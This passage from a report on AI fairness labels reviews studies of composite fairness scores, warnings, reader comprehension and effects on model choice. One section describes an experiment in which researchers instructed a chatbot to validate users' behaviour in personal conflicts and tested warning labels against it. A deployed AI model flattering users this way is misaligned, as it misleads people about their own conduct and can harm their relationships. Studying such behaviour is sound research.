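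The effect on direct ratings of fairness was weaker. On a seven-point scale, the baseline group rated the model 3.9 for fairness across races, and each of the other groups rated it 4.8. Questions about gender bias, overall bias and ethics showed no significant differences, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects on these questions. The evidence that extra detail increases agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people think a model is fair.

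None of the participants saw results by group, which would have immediately revealed the model's bias. Among people who went on to pass, the model correctly predicted a pass for 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else. But the label would need an intersectional row for Black men, because separate rows for men and for Black candidates would show smaller gaps. Correll and colleagues' results suggest putting the rates by group first and leaving out lines irrelevant to the decision, such as the prestige of the developer's university.

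Some of the researchers behind the investment experiments found a similar effect in a larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025). The 818 participants saw charts explaining a model's decisions about individual loan applicants. The original model strongly favoured men, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. In one experiment, the researchers added numbers to a chart that had left people to infer how much each characteristic mattered. Understanding rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, perceived bias rose by 0.2 and trust fell by 0.3. Lower trust was appropriate because the model was biased.

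Another of their experiments used the same biased model and changed only the chart. One version was as simple as possible, and the other showed extra plots when people moved the mouse over it. The more complicated version lowered perceived bias by about 0.3 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.2, although people's understanding of the individual predictions hardly changed. The effects are small, but a vendor could get them without improving its model, which is a good reason for a regulator or large buyer to prescribe a label's layout as well as its contents.

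### How a composite score works

A composite score reduces several fairness measures to one number. Its designer chooses the measures, puts the gaps on a common scale, gives each one a weight and adds them up. A simple score for the lender could be:

score = 100 − weighted average of the gaps, in percentage points

This table applies it to the lender's current cut-off and to the stricter and looser cut-offs for group B from the previous section. When one measure has a weight of 70%, the other three have 10% each.

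| | Current | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap in selection rate | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Gap in predictive value | 13 | 0 | 21 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **94** | 85 | 89 |
| **Score with 70% on selection rate** | 90 | 77 | **96** |
| **Score with 70% on predictive value** | 90 | **94** | 83 |

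Each cut-off ranks first under one set of weights and, if the pass mark were 92, would be the only one to pass under those weights. A reader who saw only "94, fair" could not tell whether the lender approves group B half as often as group A or treats repayers in both groups identically.

Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, proposed a more elaborate score as the basis for a fairness certificate. For each attribute, such as gender, they take the difference between every measure and its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. They then combine the results in two steps:

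Bias Index = √(average of the squared differences from the ideal)

Fairness Score = 1 − √(average of the squared Bias Indexes)

All the measures have equal weight, although squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. A score of at least 0.9 means the system is fair.

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how each measure is expressed. With the four measures in the table, the lender's current model scores 0.91 and is rated fair. If the designer replaces the 12-point difference in selection rates with the impact ratio of 0.79, which comes from the same two rates, the model scores 0.87 and is rated unfair. Adding measures on which the two groups are equal raises the score again.

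Agarwal and colleagues' own results show that a fairness score can improve while gaps between groups grow. They trained a model on a German dataset of loan applicants, then trained another after balancing the data so that men and women had good outcomes equally often. The score rose from 0.896, a fail, to 0.914, a pass. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 7 to 9 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 13 to 17.

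The score improved mainly because two of its five measures describe the training data, and the balancing had made those perfect by design. A third measure is the average of the two error-rate gaps. After balancing, the gaps had opposite signs and partly cancelled out, so their average shrank even though each gap grew. If the score is recalculated from only the three measures of the model's predictions, the first model gets 0.896 and the second 0.888, which reverses their ranking and leaves both below the passing score.

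In another case, the researchers wrote that a model for selling vehicle insurance showed no significant gender bias, although its score of 0.888 did not meet the pass mark. Four of its five measures were close to ideal. The fifth was a ratio of 0.75. A difference of only about three percentage points produced this low ratio because few customers of either gender wanted the insurance.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, has published a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems that includes a Bias Index and a Fairness Score. In *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) built a tool to apply the standard and tested it on COMPAS data. The model they call fair had gaps between groups of 19 points in the rate of favourable predictions and 23 points in the true positive rate. Their "racial bias" model had smaller gaps of 11 and 9 points. Either the results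 table has the wrong headings or training the "fair" model to be fair did not work.

The formula Prakash and colleagues print for the score compares each model with the "fair" baseline model instead of with the ideal values, so the baseline would score a perfect 1 whatever its gaps were. On the five measures in their table, the other model would score about 0.8, losing points for having smaller gaps than the baseline.

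Some designers let the people concerned choose the weights. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) proposes that stakeholders negotiate weights for eight measures. FairAware, a tool that Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, has a weighted overall score. Negotiation makes the value judgement visible to participants. But if each purchaser negotiates its own weights, a score of 94 means different things for different purchasers, and scores can no longer be compared across the market.

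People may not want to trade one kind of fairness against another. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to define fairness for a credit-rating model. The software let them combine measures by weighting them, by requiring all of them or by requiring any one. Six participants made eight combinations between them, and all eight required the model to pass every measure. Under that rule, a good result on one measure cannot make up for a bad result on another, as it can in a weighted average. If the limit for each of the lender's gaps were 15 points, the current cut-off would pass such a test and the other two would fail. Eighteen volunteers recruited through a university do not represent borrowers in general, but their approach is easier to explain than a weighted score, and readers could see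 which measure caused a failure.

### Warnings and verdicts

In their third experiment, Gaba and colleagues added a warning to some of the investment choices. The 209 participants saw bar charts, some with the notice "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models. The researchers deliberately put the notice above the fair model in some cases, rather than the biased one.

| | Chose the fair model |
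|---|---:|
| No warning | 38.0% |
| Warning on the biased model | 54.2% |
| Warning on the fair model | 25.4% |

A correct warning raised the share of fair choices by 16 percentage points, and a false one lowered it by 13. The statistical test has the same flaw as the one in the second experiment, but differences this large among 209 people are unlikely to be due to chance. Even with a correct warning, people chose the biased model almost half the time.

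The main argument for verdicts is that they are quick to read. A purchasing officer comparing a dozen products may not have time to study five measures for each group, or know what a false positive rate is. In Gaba and colleagues' experiments, a plain statement of unfairness affected choices even though the bars already showed the relevant figures. Agarwal and colleagues say that many organisations that buy AI systems lack the resources or knowledge to test them, so a certificate from a neutral body could give them some assurance. A common pass mark also makes products easy to compare if everyone uses the same measures, groups and method.

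Many participants believed the false warning over the chart, even though they could see that the fair model's two bars were the same height. Printing the figures beside a verdict is therefore not enough to protect readers from a mistake in the verdict. Professional purchasers might be more suspicious than the participants, who had no reason to expect false warnings. But purchasers would also find a mistake harder to spot, because real labels cover more groups and measures than a two-bar chart.

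Wrong or doubtful verdicts are also likely because many results lie close to a threshold. The interval for the lender's impact ratio, for example, includes the four-fifths threshold. In Agarwal and colleagues' German example, the pass and the fail differed by less than 0.02, and the researchers set aside only 150 of the original dataset's 1,000 people for testing. A different random 150 could easily have changed the verdict.

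A second objection is that every threshold depends on a value judgement about how much inequality is acceptable. The lender's 12-point gap in selection rates fails a limit of 10 points but passes a limit of 20. Statistics can show how certain the gap is, but not which limit is right. Agarwal and colleagues allow a deviation of 10%, and say the limit should be narrower where bias is less tolerable. Luo and colleagues' participants mostly chose limits between 0 and 20%, though two of the 18 set several limits for different circumstances instead of one. A fixed limit also ignores the cause of a gap, which affected how fair Tong and colleagues' participants considered a model.

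A label that prints gaps below 5 points in green, gaps from 5 to 10 in amber and larger gaps in red sets two thresholds for judging a model, even if the word "unfair" never appears. Colours that only identify groups or directions are less of a problem. Pink and blue bars had little effect on choices in Gaba and colleagues' study, and many participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study said colour helped them see which way a factor pushed a decision. Neither study tested red, amber and green as a judgement on a model, so it is unclear whether those colours would sway people as much as the written warning did.

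Verdicts are easiest to justify when a law or regulator has already set the threshold and someone other than the vendor applies it. The label should then name the measure and the limit, as in "selection rate for group B is below four-fifths of group A's", instead of calling the whole model unfair. It should also allow the result "too uncertain to tell", which is the right one for the lender. Where no such rule exists, it is better to print the rates and intervals and let decision makers set their own limits before they see the products. A hospital that requires a true positive rate of 75% for every group can check each label against that figure almost as quickly as it could look for a green light.

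## Whether readers understand the figures

A hospital that checks labels against a minimum true positive rate needs staff who know what that rate means. It is easy to overestimate how many do, because people can use a label successfully without understanding it. A reader of the lender's label might correctly identify group B as worse served without knowing what the group's predictive value of 73% means. Another might feel sure they understand that figure but mistake it for the share of group B's repayers who got a loan. Finding the worst-served group, understanding a measure and feeling sure of understanding it are therefore different things, and testing one provides little evidence about the others.

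### Finding the worst-served group

Verheyden and colleagues measured all three with FairAware, their dashboard for checking a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They designed it with a company of more than 15,000 employees, and interviewed inclusion experts, human-resources (HR) staff and a job seeker along the way. It has four measures:

- Group balance is the difference between a group's rate of vacancy suggestions and the average rate.
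- The impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most favoured group.
- Consistency is how often similar candidates get the same result.
- What-if fairness is how often a result would change if one attribute, such as gender, were different.

The dashboard converts all four to a scale where higher is better and combines them into an overall score, using weights the user can change. Its main page shows the three groups with the lowest overall scores.

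The study's 70 participants, half HR employees and half job seekers, were recruited online. After a tutorial of about nine minutes and a test of understanding, they used the dashboard for about 17 minutes. In the first task, they chose an attribute such as age and named the group that experienced the most bias. Forty-two answered correctly, 14 answered wrongly, and 14 gave unclear answers, usually by writing an attribute such as gender without saying which group they meant. Only four people named the wrong group, so more than 42 may have been able to find the right one on the screen. HR employees did no better than job seekers.

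Among the measures of understanding, workload and time, only time on task significantly predicted success. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people need longer with the tool. That may be true, but they did not assign people different amounts of time, and careful people may take longer and answer better.

The task was also easier than reading most fairness labels would be. The overall score put everything on one scale, so participants only had to find the lowest number. On a label with separate rates, readers must know whether a high or low value is bad for each one. For a cancer screening model, for example, a low true positive rate is bad but a low false positive rate is good.

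The researchers used synthetic candidates, which let them plant known disparities by giving women and people aged 54 or older an average of two fewer skills. Gaps in real records may be harder to find. The participants' answers also didn't affect anyone's job. The study had only one session, so it can't show whether people improve with practice.

### Understanding what a measure means

Verheyden and colleagues tested understanding with nine questions. Some were factual, and others required participants to predict what the dashboard would do, such as how the overall score would change if one measure got worse. Nearly half the marks were for explanations in the participant's own words. The median score rose from 39.6% before people used the dashboard to 43.2% afterwards. The improvement was statistically significant, but some of it may have come from practice, since participants answered the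 same questions both times and no comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard.

Questions involving the overall score carried 72% of the marks, and direct questions about the definitions of measures carried only 16%. The low results therefore reflect how well people understand a composite score more than how well they understand the measures behind it. During the design stage, one person wondered whether a score of 77% meant that 77 people in 100 were treated fairly. None of the four measures depends on whether the system's suggestions were right, so the study does not show whether readers understand true positive rates, false positive rates or predictive value.

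The two most useful questions for label designers were about the impact ratio, though neither is a sufficient test alone. The first asked participants to choose the correct meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from four options, and 57% got it right before using the dashboard and 61% afterwards. The second asked them to explain the ratio in their own words, with those options still visible. Of the 40 people who had chosen correctly the first time, 16 got no marks for their explanation. Of the other 30, 11 got full marks, which participants could earn by saying that the ratio compares a group with the most privileged one, without interpreting any number.

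Specialists can also misstate what a figure means. Verheyden and colleagues write at one point that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their own definition a ratio close to 1 means groups receive suggestions at similar rates. A label should state beside each figure which direction is better.

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), an older study of the American public, provides evidence on error rates. In two online surveys, people read a fairness rule and answered questions about it. In the first, 147 people read a rule requiring equal selection rates and answered an average of 6.2 of nine questions correctly. In the second, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules, which required equal selection rates, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or equality on both kinds of error.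 The average score was 53%, but people could have earned much of that by guessing, since most of the original nine questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no.

The rule about false negatives was the hardest, with scores 11 percentage points lower than for equal selection rates, after allowing for education. People with a degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. The comparison between rules is rough because Saha and colleagues dropped questions that did not fit well with the others, leaving four for the false negative rule and seven or eight for each of the other rules.

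In hiring, the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the employer rejects. Saha and colleagues suspect that people had trouble understanding why an employer would reject someone qualified. If so, it may be better for a label to print the true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants who are hired, which gives the same information. The surveys did not test that wording.

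People also replace a definition with their own idea of fairness. In the first survey, the 57 participants who said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas averaged below five out of nine. Those who said they had used only the definition averaged 7.1.

People seem to do better when they get more help. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) studied how 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit-rating model. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a tool that offered plain-language definitions, charts and worked calculations. Participants chose which attributes to check, which measure to use for each and how much unfairness to accept.

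Luo and colleagues concluded from participants' spoken reasoning that all of them had understood the measures, but did not test their understanding. One participant thought that any model that met one measure would also meet another. The first requires that changing an attribute, such as gender, leaves a person's result unchanged, and the second requires that similar people get the same result. But a model that ignores gender can still accept one applicant and reject a nearly identical one if their scores fall on either side of the cut-off. Nine participants said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand. The participants as a whole were highly educated, since 29 of the 30 people recruited had a degree.

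None of the 26 chose equal selection rates, the rule that Saha and colleagues' participants had understood best. The settings differed, but it would be risky to choose a label's measures only because they are easy to explain.

Technical readers misread labels as well. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people about labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. The labels showed ratings of image-recognition models for properties such as energy use, accuracy and robustness, but not fairness. One interviewee thought robustness meant that the model seldom made things up, when it meant that the model could cope with deliberately altered images. Others couldn't tell how the separate ratings produced the overall one, or what the colours meant.

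Fischer and colleagues found the labels too technical for lay readers and too shallow for experts. Their evidence about experts is stronger, because 11 of the 16 participants had trained models themselves and only one was a beginner. Some of the concern about lay readers therefore came from engineers guessing what other people would understand.

### Feeling that one understands

After the FairAware session, participants rated how well they understood the system. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures rank people identically. The ratings were more closely related to what participants had said beforehand about their familiarity with the subject, and to how demanding they found the tasks:

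| | Correlation with felt understanding | Correlation with test score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiarity with fairness measures | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Workload | −0.43 | −0.17 |

Verheyden and colleagues conclude that familiarity increases confidence but not understanding. Their data don't justify the claim about understanding, because with 70 people, a measured correlation of 0.20 is consistent with a true correlation of anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The ratings were also more about using the system than about what its measures mean. One statement was about knowing how to get insights from the system without understanding exactly how it works, and someone could truthfully agree with it and still fail the test.

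Saha and colleagues asked people whether they were confident that they could apply the rule. Confidence correlated with scores at 0.39 in their first survey and was unrelated to them in the second. A vendor's report that purchasers found its label clear is therefore weak evidence that they understand it. A committee should also be wary of deferring to a member who claims to know about fairness measures.

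A lack of complaints doesn't mean that readers have understood and approved of a measure. In Saha and colleagues' first survey, people who disagreed with the rule scored 7.0 on comprehension on average, and people who agreed with it scored 5.5. The second survey found the same pattern, but the correlation was very weak, at about 0.1.

### What might help

Plain-language definitions are clearly not enough to ensure that readers understand the figures. FairAware had a one-sentence definition of each measure, with examples, and Saha and colleagues wrote their rules for a general audience. Neither study compared plain definitions with technical ones, so we don't know how much the plain wording helped. Interviews during FairAware's design suggest that details of wording matter. One of the five interviewees found the description of a low impact ratio too positive and suggested adding the word "only".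 Two were confused by a mention of the 80% rule, and the designers decided to remove it.

Layered labels, which put more detail behind a short first page, might suit both lay readers and experts. One of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees suggested a second page to explain the measures. But people do not always learn from an explanation. In the FairAware study, the 28 participants who named the page of definitions as one of the most helpful parts scored no higher than the others (45.0% compared with 45.3%).

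The best evidence on what extra layers should contain comes from research on a different kind of chart. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied charts that explain a model's prediction about one credit applicant, for example by showing how much each input value raised or lowered the applicant's score. People often use such a chart to answer questions it can't answer, such as whether the score would rise if one of those values increased. In interviews with nine people, additional charts did not reliably correct these mistakes.

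Xuan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 316 people. Some saw only a chart and a brief note. Others could also question a chatbot, which either explained what the chart could not show or did this and supplied a second chart that answered the question. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot:

| | Chart of each factor's influence | Chart of how the score changes with one factor |
|---|---:|---:|
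| Chart and note only | 49% | 40% |
| With an explanation of the chart's limits | 62% | 49% |
| With that explanation and a suitable second chart | 76% | 72% |

These are large improvements, though the people who used a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was that you cannot tell from the chart, which favoured people who had just learned about its limits. But scores on the other four questions rose too, so participants had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell".

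A fairness label could apply the same idea by noting beside a figure what it doesn't show and where to find that information. The lender's label might read, "The model approves 80% of people in group B who would repay. For the share of approved borrowers who repay, see predictive value." This is the most promising remedy, but it still needs to be tested with fairness figures.

The evidence for training is weaker. FairAware's participants scored about 40% straight after their tutorial. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant people parole, with and without AI recommendations. In one condition, participants also saw charts of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, which the researchers had generated with random numbers. Participants first watched a short training video, because people in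 a pilot study had struggled with part of the chart.

With the charts, the gaps in participants' accuracy between racial groups and between the sexes were smaller. However, participants made eight decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with recommendations and charts. Average gaps shrink when each person makes more decisions, even if nobody is biased. The last column gives the gap one would expect from chance alone if people had a 60% chance of being right about every case, which was roughly their actual accuracy:

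| | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| AI recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But chance could account for the whole fall in the gaps. The study also did not test whether participants understood the charts, or compare people who had watched the video with people who hadn't. It is therefore not good evidence for training.

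Verheyden and colleagues recommend comprehension checks, such as a pop-up asking whether the overall score would rise or fall if one measure got worse. A wrong answer could bring up a short explanation. They have not tested this, and their results suggest that many people who can't explain the measure would still pass a multiple-choice check. A better question for the lender's label might be "Of 100 people in group B who would repay, how many does the model approve?", because the reader has to pick the right figure from several and apply it.

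They also suggest that group decisions give less weight to the opinions of people who do badly on such checks. That is hard to justify when people take part because the model affects them. If scores depend on education, as they did in Saha and colleagues' second survey, the rule would reduce the influence of less educated people. Someone can know what it is like to be wrongly refused a loan without being able to define a false negative rate. For a purchasing committee, a check that leads to an explanation would take little effort and seems worth trying.

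### When finding the worst-served group is enough

Some decisions require little more than noticing a low figure. A purchasing officer who sees that a model does worst for group B can ask the vendor why, request a larger test or pass the label to a statistician. If the officer has misunderstood the measure, the mistake usually leads only to a short conversation. A reader with limited knowledge can also check a label against a minimum that someone else has set, as long as the label uses the same measure and shows whether higher or lower figures are better.

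Choosing between models requires more than finding the worst-served group. Suppose the lender is choosing between the stricter and looser cut-offs for group B discussed earlier. With the stricter one, the model approves 60% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 80% in group A. With the looser one, only 64% of the people it approves in group B repay, compared with 86% in group A. Group B looks worse served on both labels, so the lender has to decide whether it is worse to refuse people who would repay or to lend to people who will default, and must know which figure describes which mistake.

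A label that people can use only to find the worst-served group is not enough for setting weights or limits, deciding how to respond to a gap, or justifying a decision to someone the model rejected. Verheyden and colleagues also warn against basing decisions on what people find in a first short session.

Not every committee member needs to master the measures. Members could decide in ordinary language which mistakes matter most, and a trained colleague could then find the matching lines on the label. It is less clear what happens when nobody has that training. FairAware's participants worked alone, so the study doesn't show whether committee members would correct each other's misreadings or follow the most confident person.

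## Whether labels change which model people choose and how they use it

A committee could read the lender's label correctly, discuss it for an hour, and still buy the same model and use it in the same way. A label can affect four outcomes, and evidence about one of them says little about the others:

- Opinion is what readers think of a model, such as how fair or trustworthy it seems.
- Choice is which model they pick, or whether they use one at all.
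- Reliance is how far people follow the chosen model's predictions in individual cases.
- Developer changes are what the people who build a model do differently because of the label.

A change in opinion helps people only if it leads to one of the other three. To show that a label caused a change, researchers also need to compare people who see the label with similar people who don't, and several of the studies most relevant to fairness labels lack that comparison.

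### Choosing between models

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 people with some background in AI to choose a model for flagging toxic comments on a social network. Model A was a standard model. The researchers had trained model B to give the same answer when only an identity word changed, for example from "American" to "gay", and model C to be about equally accurate on comments that mentioned different groups.

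Participants picked a model four times, each time after seeing something new:

| After seeing | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy on comments mentioning certain minorities | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Four sentences with the identity words swapped | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Ten tests of their own | 9 | 11 | 4 |

At least 12 of the 24 people changed their choice of model when they saw the figures by group. Ashktorab and colleagues published only totals, but at least 11 people must have switched from model A, and the one person who had first chosen model B switched to C.

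Most of model A's early supporters wanted to catch as many toxic comments as possible. The group figures showed that, for one minority group, model A was right about only 59.5% of harmless comments and would have flagged the other 40%. Of the 12 people who picked model C after seeing these figures, seven wanted fewer harmless comments flagged and five wanted a balance between the two kinds of error. The ten who picked model A had seen the same figures, but they pointed out that it caught more of the toxic comments that mentioned minorities (94.2% for the same group). Both sides thought they were protecting minorities, but they disagreed about which error hurt minorities more.

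Models B and C were nearly identical on the researchers' summary measures. Accuracy on minority groups differed from overall accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points for B and 4.6 for C, and changing an identity word left the answer the same for 74% of comments with B and 72% with C. Yet participants preferred C by 12 to 2 on one page and B by 16 to 1 on the next. The groups and sentences shown on each page seem to have influenced participants more than the models' overall fairness did. A vendor could exploit this by choosing which rows appear on its own label.

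The study had no control group that chose repeatedly without seeing fairness figures. Asking people to choose again after a page about bias also hints that they should reconsider, so some people may have switched because of the question rather than the figures.

*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) gave people a harder choice, because every model had an obvious flaw. The 502 participants, recruited online in the United States, each compared two models for deciding whether to grant defendants bail. The models could differ in their accuracy, their false positive rate (the share of people denied bail among those who would have turned up for trial), the share of defendants they granted bail, and whether they used race as an input. In each pair, one model was equal for Black and white defendants on one of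 these properties and unequal on another, and the second model was the reverse.

Participants most clearly preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. When the unequal figures were worse for white defendants, 54% preferred the model with equal false positive rates and 15% preferred the model with equal accuracy; the split was 57% to 18% when the figures were worse for Black defendants. Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to equal chances of bail, by 47% to 16%, but only when white defendants were worse off. They showed no significant preference in the other nine versions of the comparison, where at least 24% favoured each side every time.

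A difference in average accuracy between the two models in the survey may explain part of the main result. The model with equal false positive rates was 79% accurate for one group and 53% for the other, a simple average of 66%. The alternative was 61% accurate for both groups. Average false positive rates were almost the same, at 35% and 34.5%, so some participants may simply have picked the model that was more accurate overall.

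Participants could also say whether they would prefer a human judge to either model. In eight of the 12 versions they significantly preferred the judge, with majorities of 58% to 81%. They saw error rates for the models but none for judges, so the comparison was uneven. A fairness label could similarly lead a hospital or employer to reject a model with visible gaps and keep an existing process whose gaps nobody has measured. Where results for current practice exist, printing them beside the model's would help.

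Everyone in Harrison and colleagues' survey saw figures broken down by group, so the survey shows what people prefer when they have such figures, but not whether the figures changed their preferences.

In *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?*, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023) compared people's choices with and without fairness measures. For a homework assignment, 54 software engineering students each built models with three programs, using a different dataset for each program, and selected the best ones. Scikit-learn is a standard toolkit with no fairness measures, while AI Fairness 360 calculates them. Fairkit-learn, the researchers' own program, plots fairness against accuracy and shows only the models whose fairness can't be improved without losing accuracy, or the reverse.

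When asked to find the fairest model, students chose fairer models with Fairkit-learn or AI Fairness 360 than with scikit-learn, and generally did best with AI Fairness 360. When asked to balance fairness and accuracy, they did best with Fairkit-learn, with almost no loss of accuracy. Students who had only scikit-learn often judged fairness by accuracy. Eight chose a model as the fairest because its accuracy was high, and three because it was low.

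This is good evidence that people who want a fair model find it easier to choose one when they can see fairness figures. It doesn't show that the figures make people want a fair model, because the assignment told the students to look for fairness. The programs also differed in more than the information they displayed, since Fairkit-learn automatically searches large numbers of models and may have given its users better ones to choose from. Johnson and colleagues report that students sometimes missed the fairest model even when they had the figures.

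None of these three studies randomly assigned whether people saw results by group when choosing between finished models. The investment experiments by Gaba and colleagues did not either. They tested the effect of adding a warning, but showed everyone the returns for men and women.

### Opinion and reliance

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a preregistered experiment with chatbot warnings, did include a group that saw no label. The 2,610 participants each described a real conflict with another person to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner above the conversation stating only that the chatbot was AI. Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third version added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

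The plain statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. This table compares the two explicit warnings with no label, in standard deviations, and gives 95% intervals for the last two rows:

| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
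| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The effects on trust are statistically significant but small. A difference of 0.18 standard deviations means that a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who didn't see it about 55% of the time. With no effect, this would be 50%.

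The last two rows show how far the chatbot's advice swayed people, and neither warning significantly changed either measure. The warnings may still have had an effect, because three of the four intervals include a benefit of 0.15, which the researchers had decided in advance was the smallest effect worth caring about. A large benefit is unlikely given these results, but a modest one is still possible. The experiment measured what people believed and intended just after the conversation, and did not check whether they later apologised.

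One possible explanation is that the warnings affected how people judged the chatbot on reflection, but not how they felt about the conversation. Participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and validated as those who didn't. They may also have thought the warning applied to other people.

The experiment's main lesson for fairness labels is that a change in readers' opinion of a model is weak evidence of a change in how they use it. A regulator who tests a draft label by asking readers how much they trust the model won't learn whether they would follow its predictions less. The experiment also gives reason to doubt vague cautions such as "this model may perform less well for some groups", which, like the banner, give readers nothing specific to do.

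The sizes of these effects do not apply to fairness labels, because flattery affects how people see themselves, unlike a prediction about a loan applicant. Participants also had no other chatbot to choose. Of these outcomes, willingness to use the chatbot again is the closest to a purchasing decision, and it fell slightly.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found almost the opposite pattern, in which information affected how people used a system but not what they thought of it. They gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what satellite images showed or identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but only two of five items of one difficult type and one of five of another. Two similar kinds of woodpecker, for example, made up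 one difficult type.

A third of the participants worked without AI, a third saw its answers, and the rest saw its answers plus a note beside each difficult item on how often the AI was right about items of that type. People with the notes were more accurate than people without AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people without AI were already about 90% accurate.

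For labels, the more important comparison is between people who had the notes and people who had only the AI's answers. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task, though with only about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate effects. The notes clearly helped in one case, where people who saw only the AI's answers identified woodpeckers less accurately than people with no AI, and adding the notes eliminated that drop. Participants rated the AI about as trustworthy and helpful with the notes as without them.

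The notes did not improve participants' accuracy on the difficult hotel reviews, although they could have. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who knew the AI was right only 20% of the time could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do with the information. A label or alert may therefore need to include a recommended action as well as the figure, for example "ask a second radiologist to read this scan".

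The study's groups were types of item, not people, and its notes appeared while people were making decisions. A fairness label is usually a page that someone reads weeks earlier. A hospital could copy relevant figures from the label into the software its clinicians use, so that they see how often the model misses the disease in patients like the one they are examining.

Doing this well means choosing the right figure. Suppose the lender wants staff to double-check some of the model's rejections. Its true positive rate is 80% in both groups, which suggests that it makes no difference where they look. But of the 352 people the model rejects in group A, 96 would have repaid, or 27%. In group B it is 16 of 112, or 14%. An hour spent on rejections in group A would find about twice as many good borrowers. None of the five measures on the lender's label shows this directly, although the vendor could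 work it out from the same four counts. (The lender would also have to check that the law allows it to review the two groups differently.)

### What developers do

Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, tested whether fairness information changes the models people build. They gave 34 non-experts ten minutes to build a model that predicts mortgage approvals, and told them to make it perform as well as possible. All participants saw their model's accuracy and F1 score. Half, chosen at random, also saw a caution if they selected race, gender or ethnicity as an input, and a chart of the true positive rate for each group after training.

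| Average for final models | Performance figures only | With caution and chart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest gap in true positive rate | 14 points | 5 points |
| Sensitive attributes used, out of three | 2.4 | 1.1 |

These differences are large, and unlike the students who used Fairkit-learn, the participants were not told to look for fairness. But Li and Toxtli-Hernández did not test the caution and the chart separately, so the differences may be due mostly to the caution rather than the chart, which is the part that resembles a fairness label. They also report the gaps without the rates behind them, so some participants may have narrowed a gap by making results worse for the better-off group. They recruited only 48 people and excluded 14 of them for failing attention checks or not following instructions.

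Professional developers might do more to publish and improve results by group if labels attracted users. The best available test of whether documentation attracts users comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 43% of the models on the site in October 2022 had model cards, and that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This could be because developers take more trouble over popular models.

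To find out, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards had been missing or very short. The team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone. They added the cards in two batches, a week apart:

| | Models with new cards | Change in downloads with new cards | Change in comparison models |
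|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

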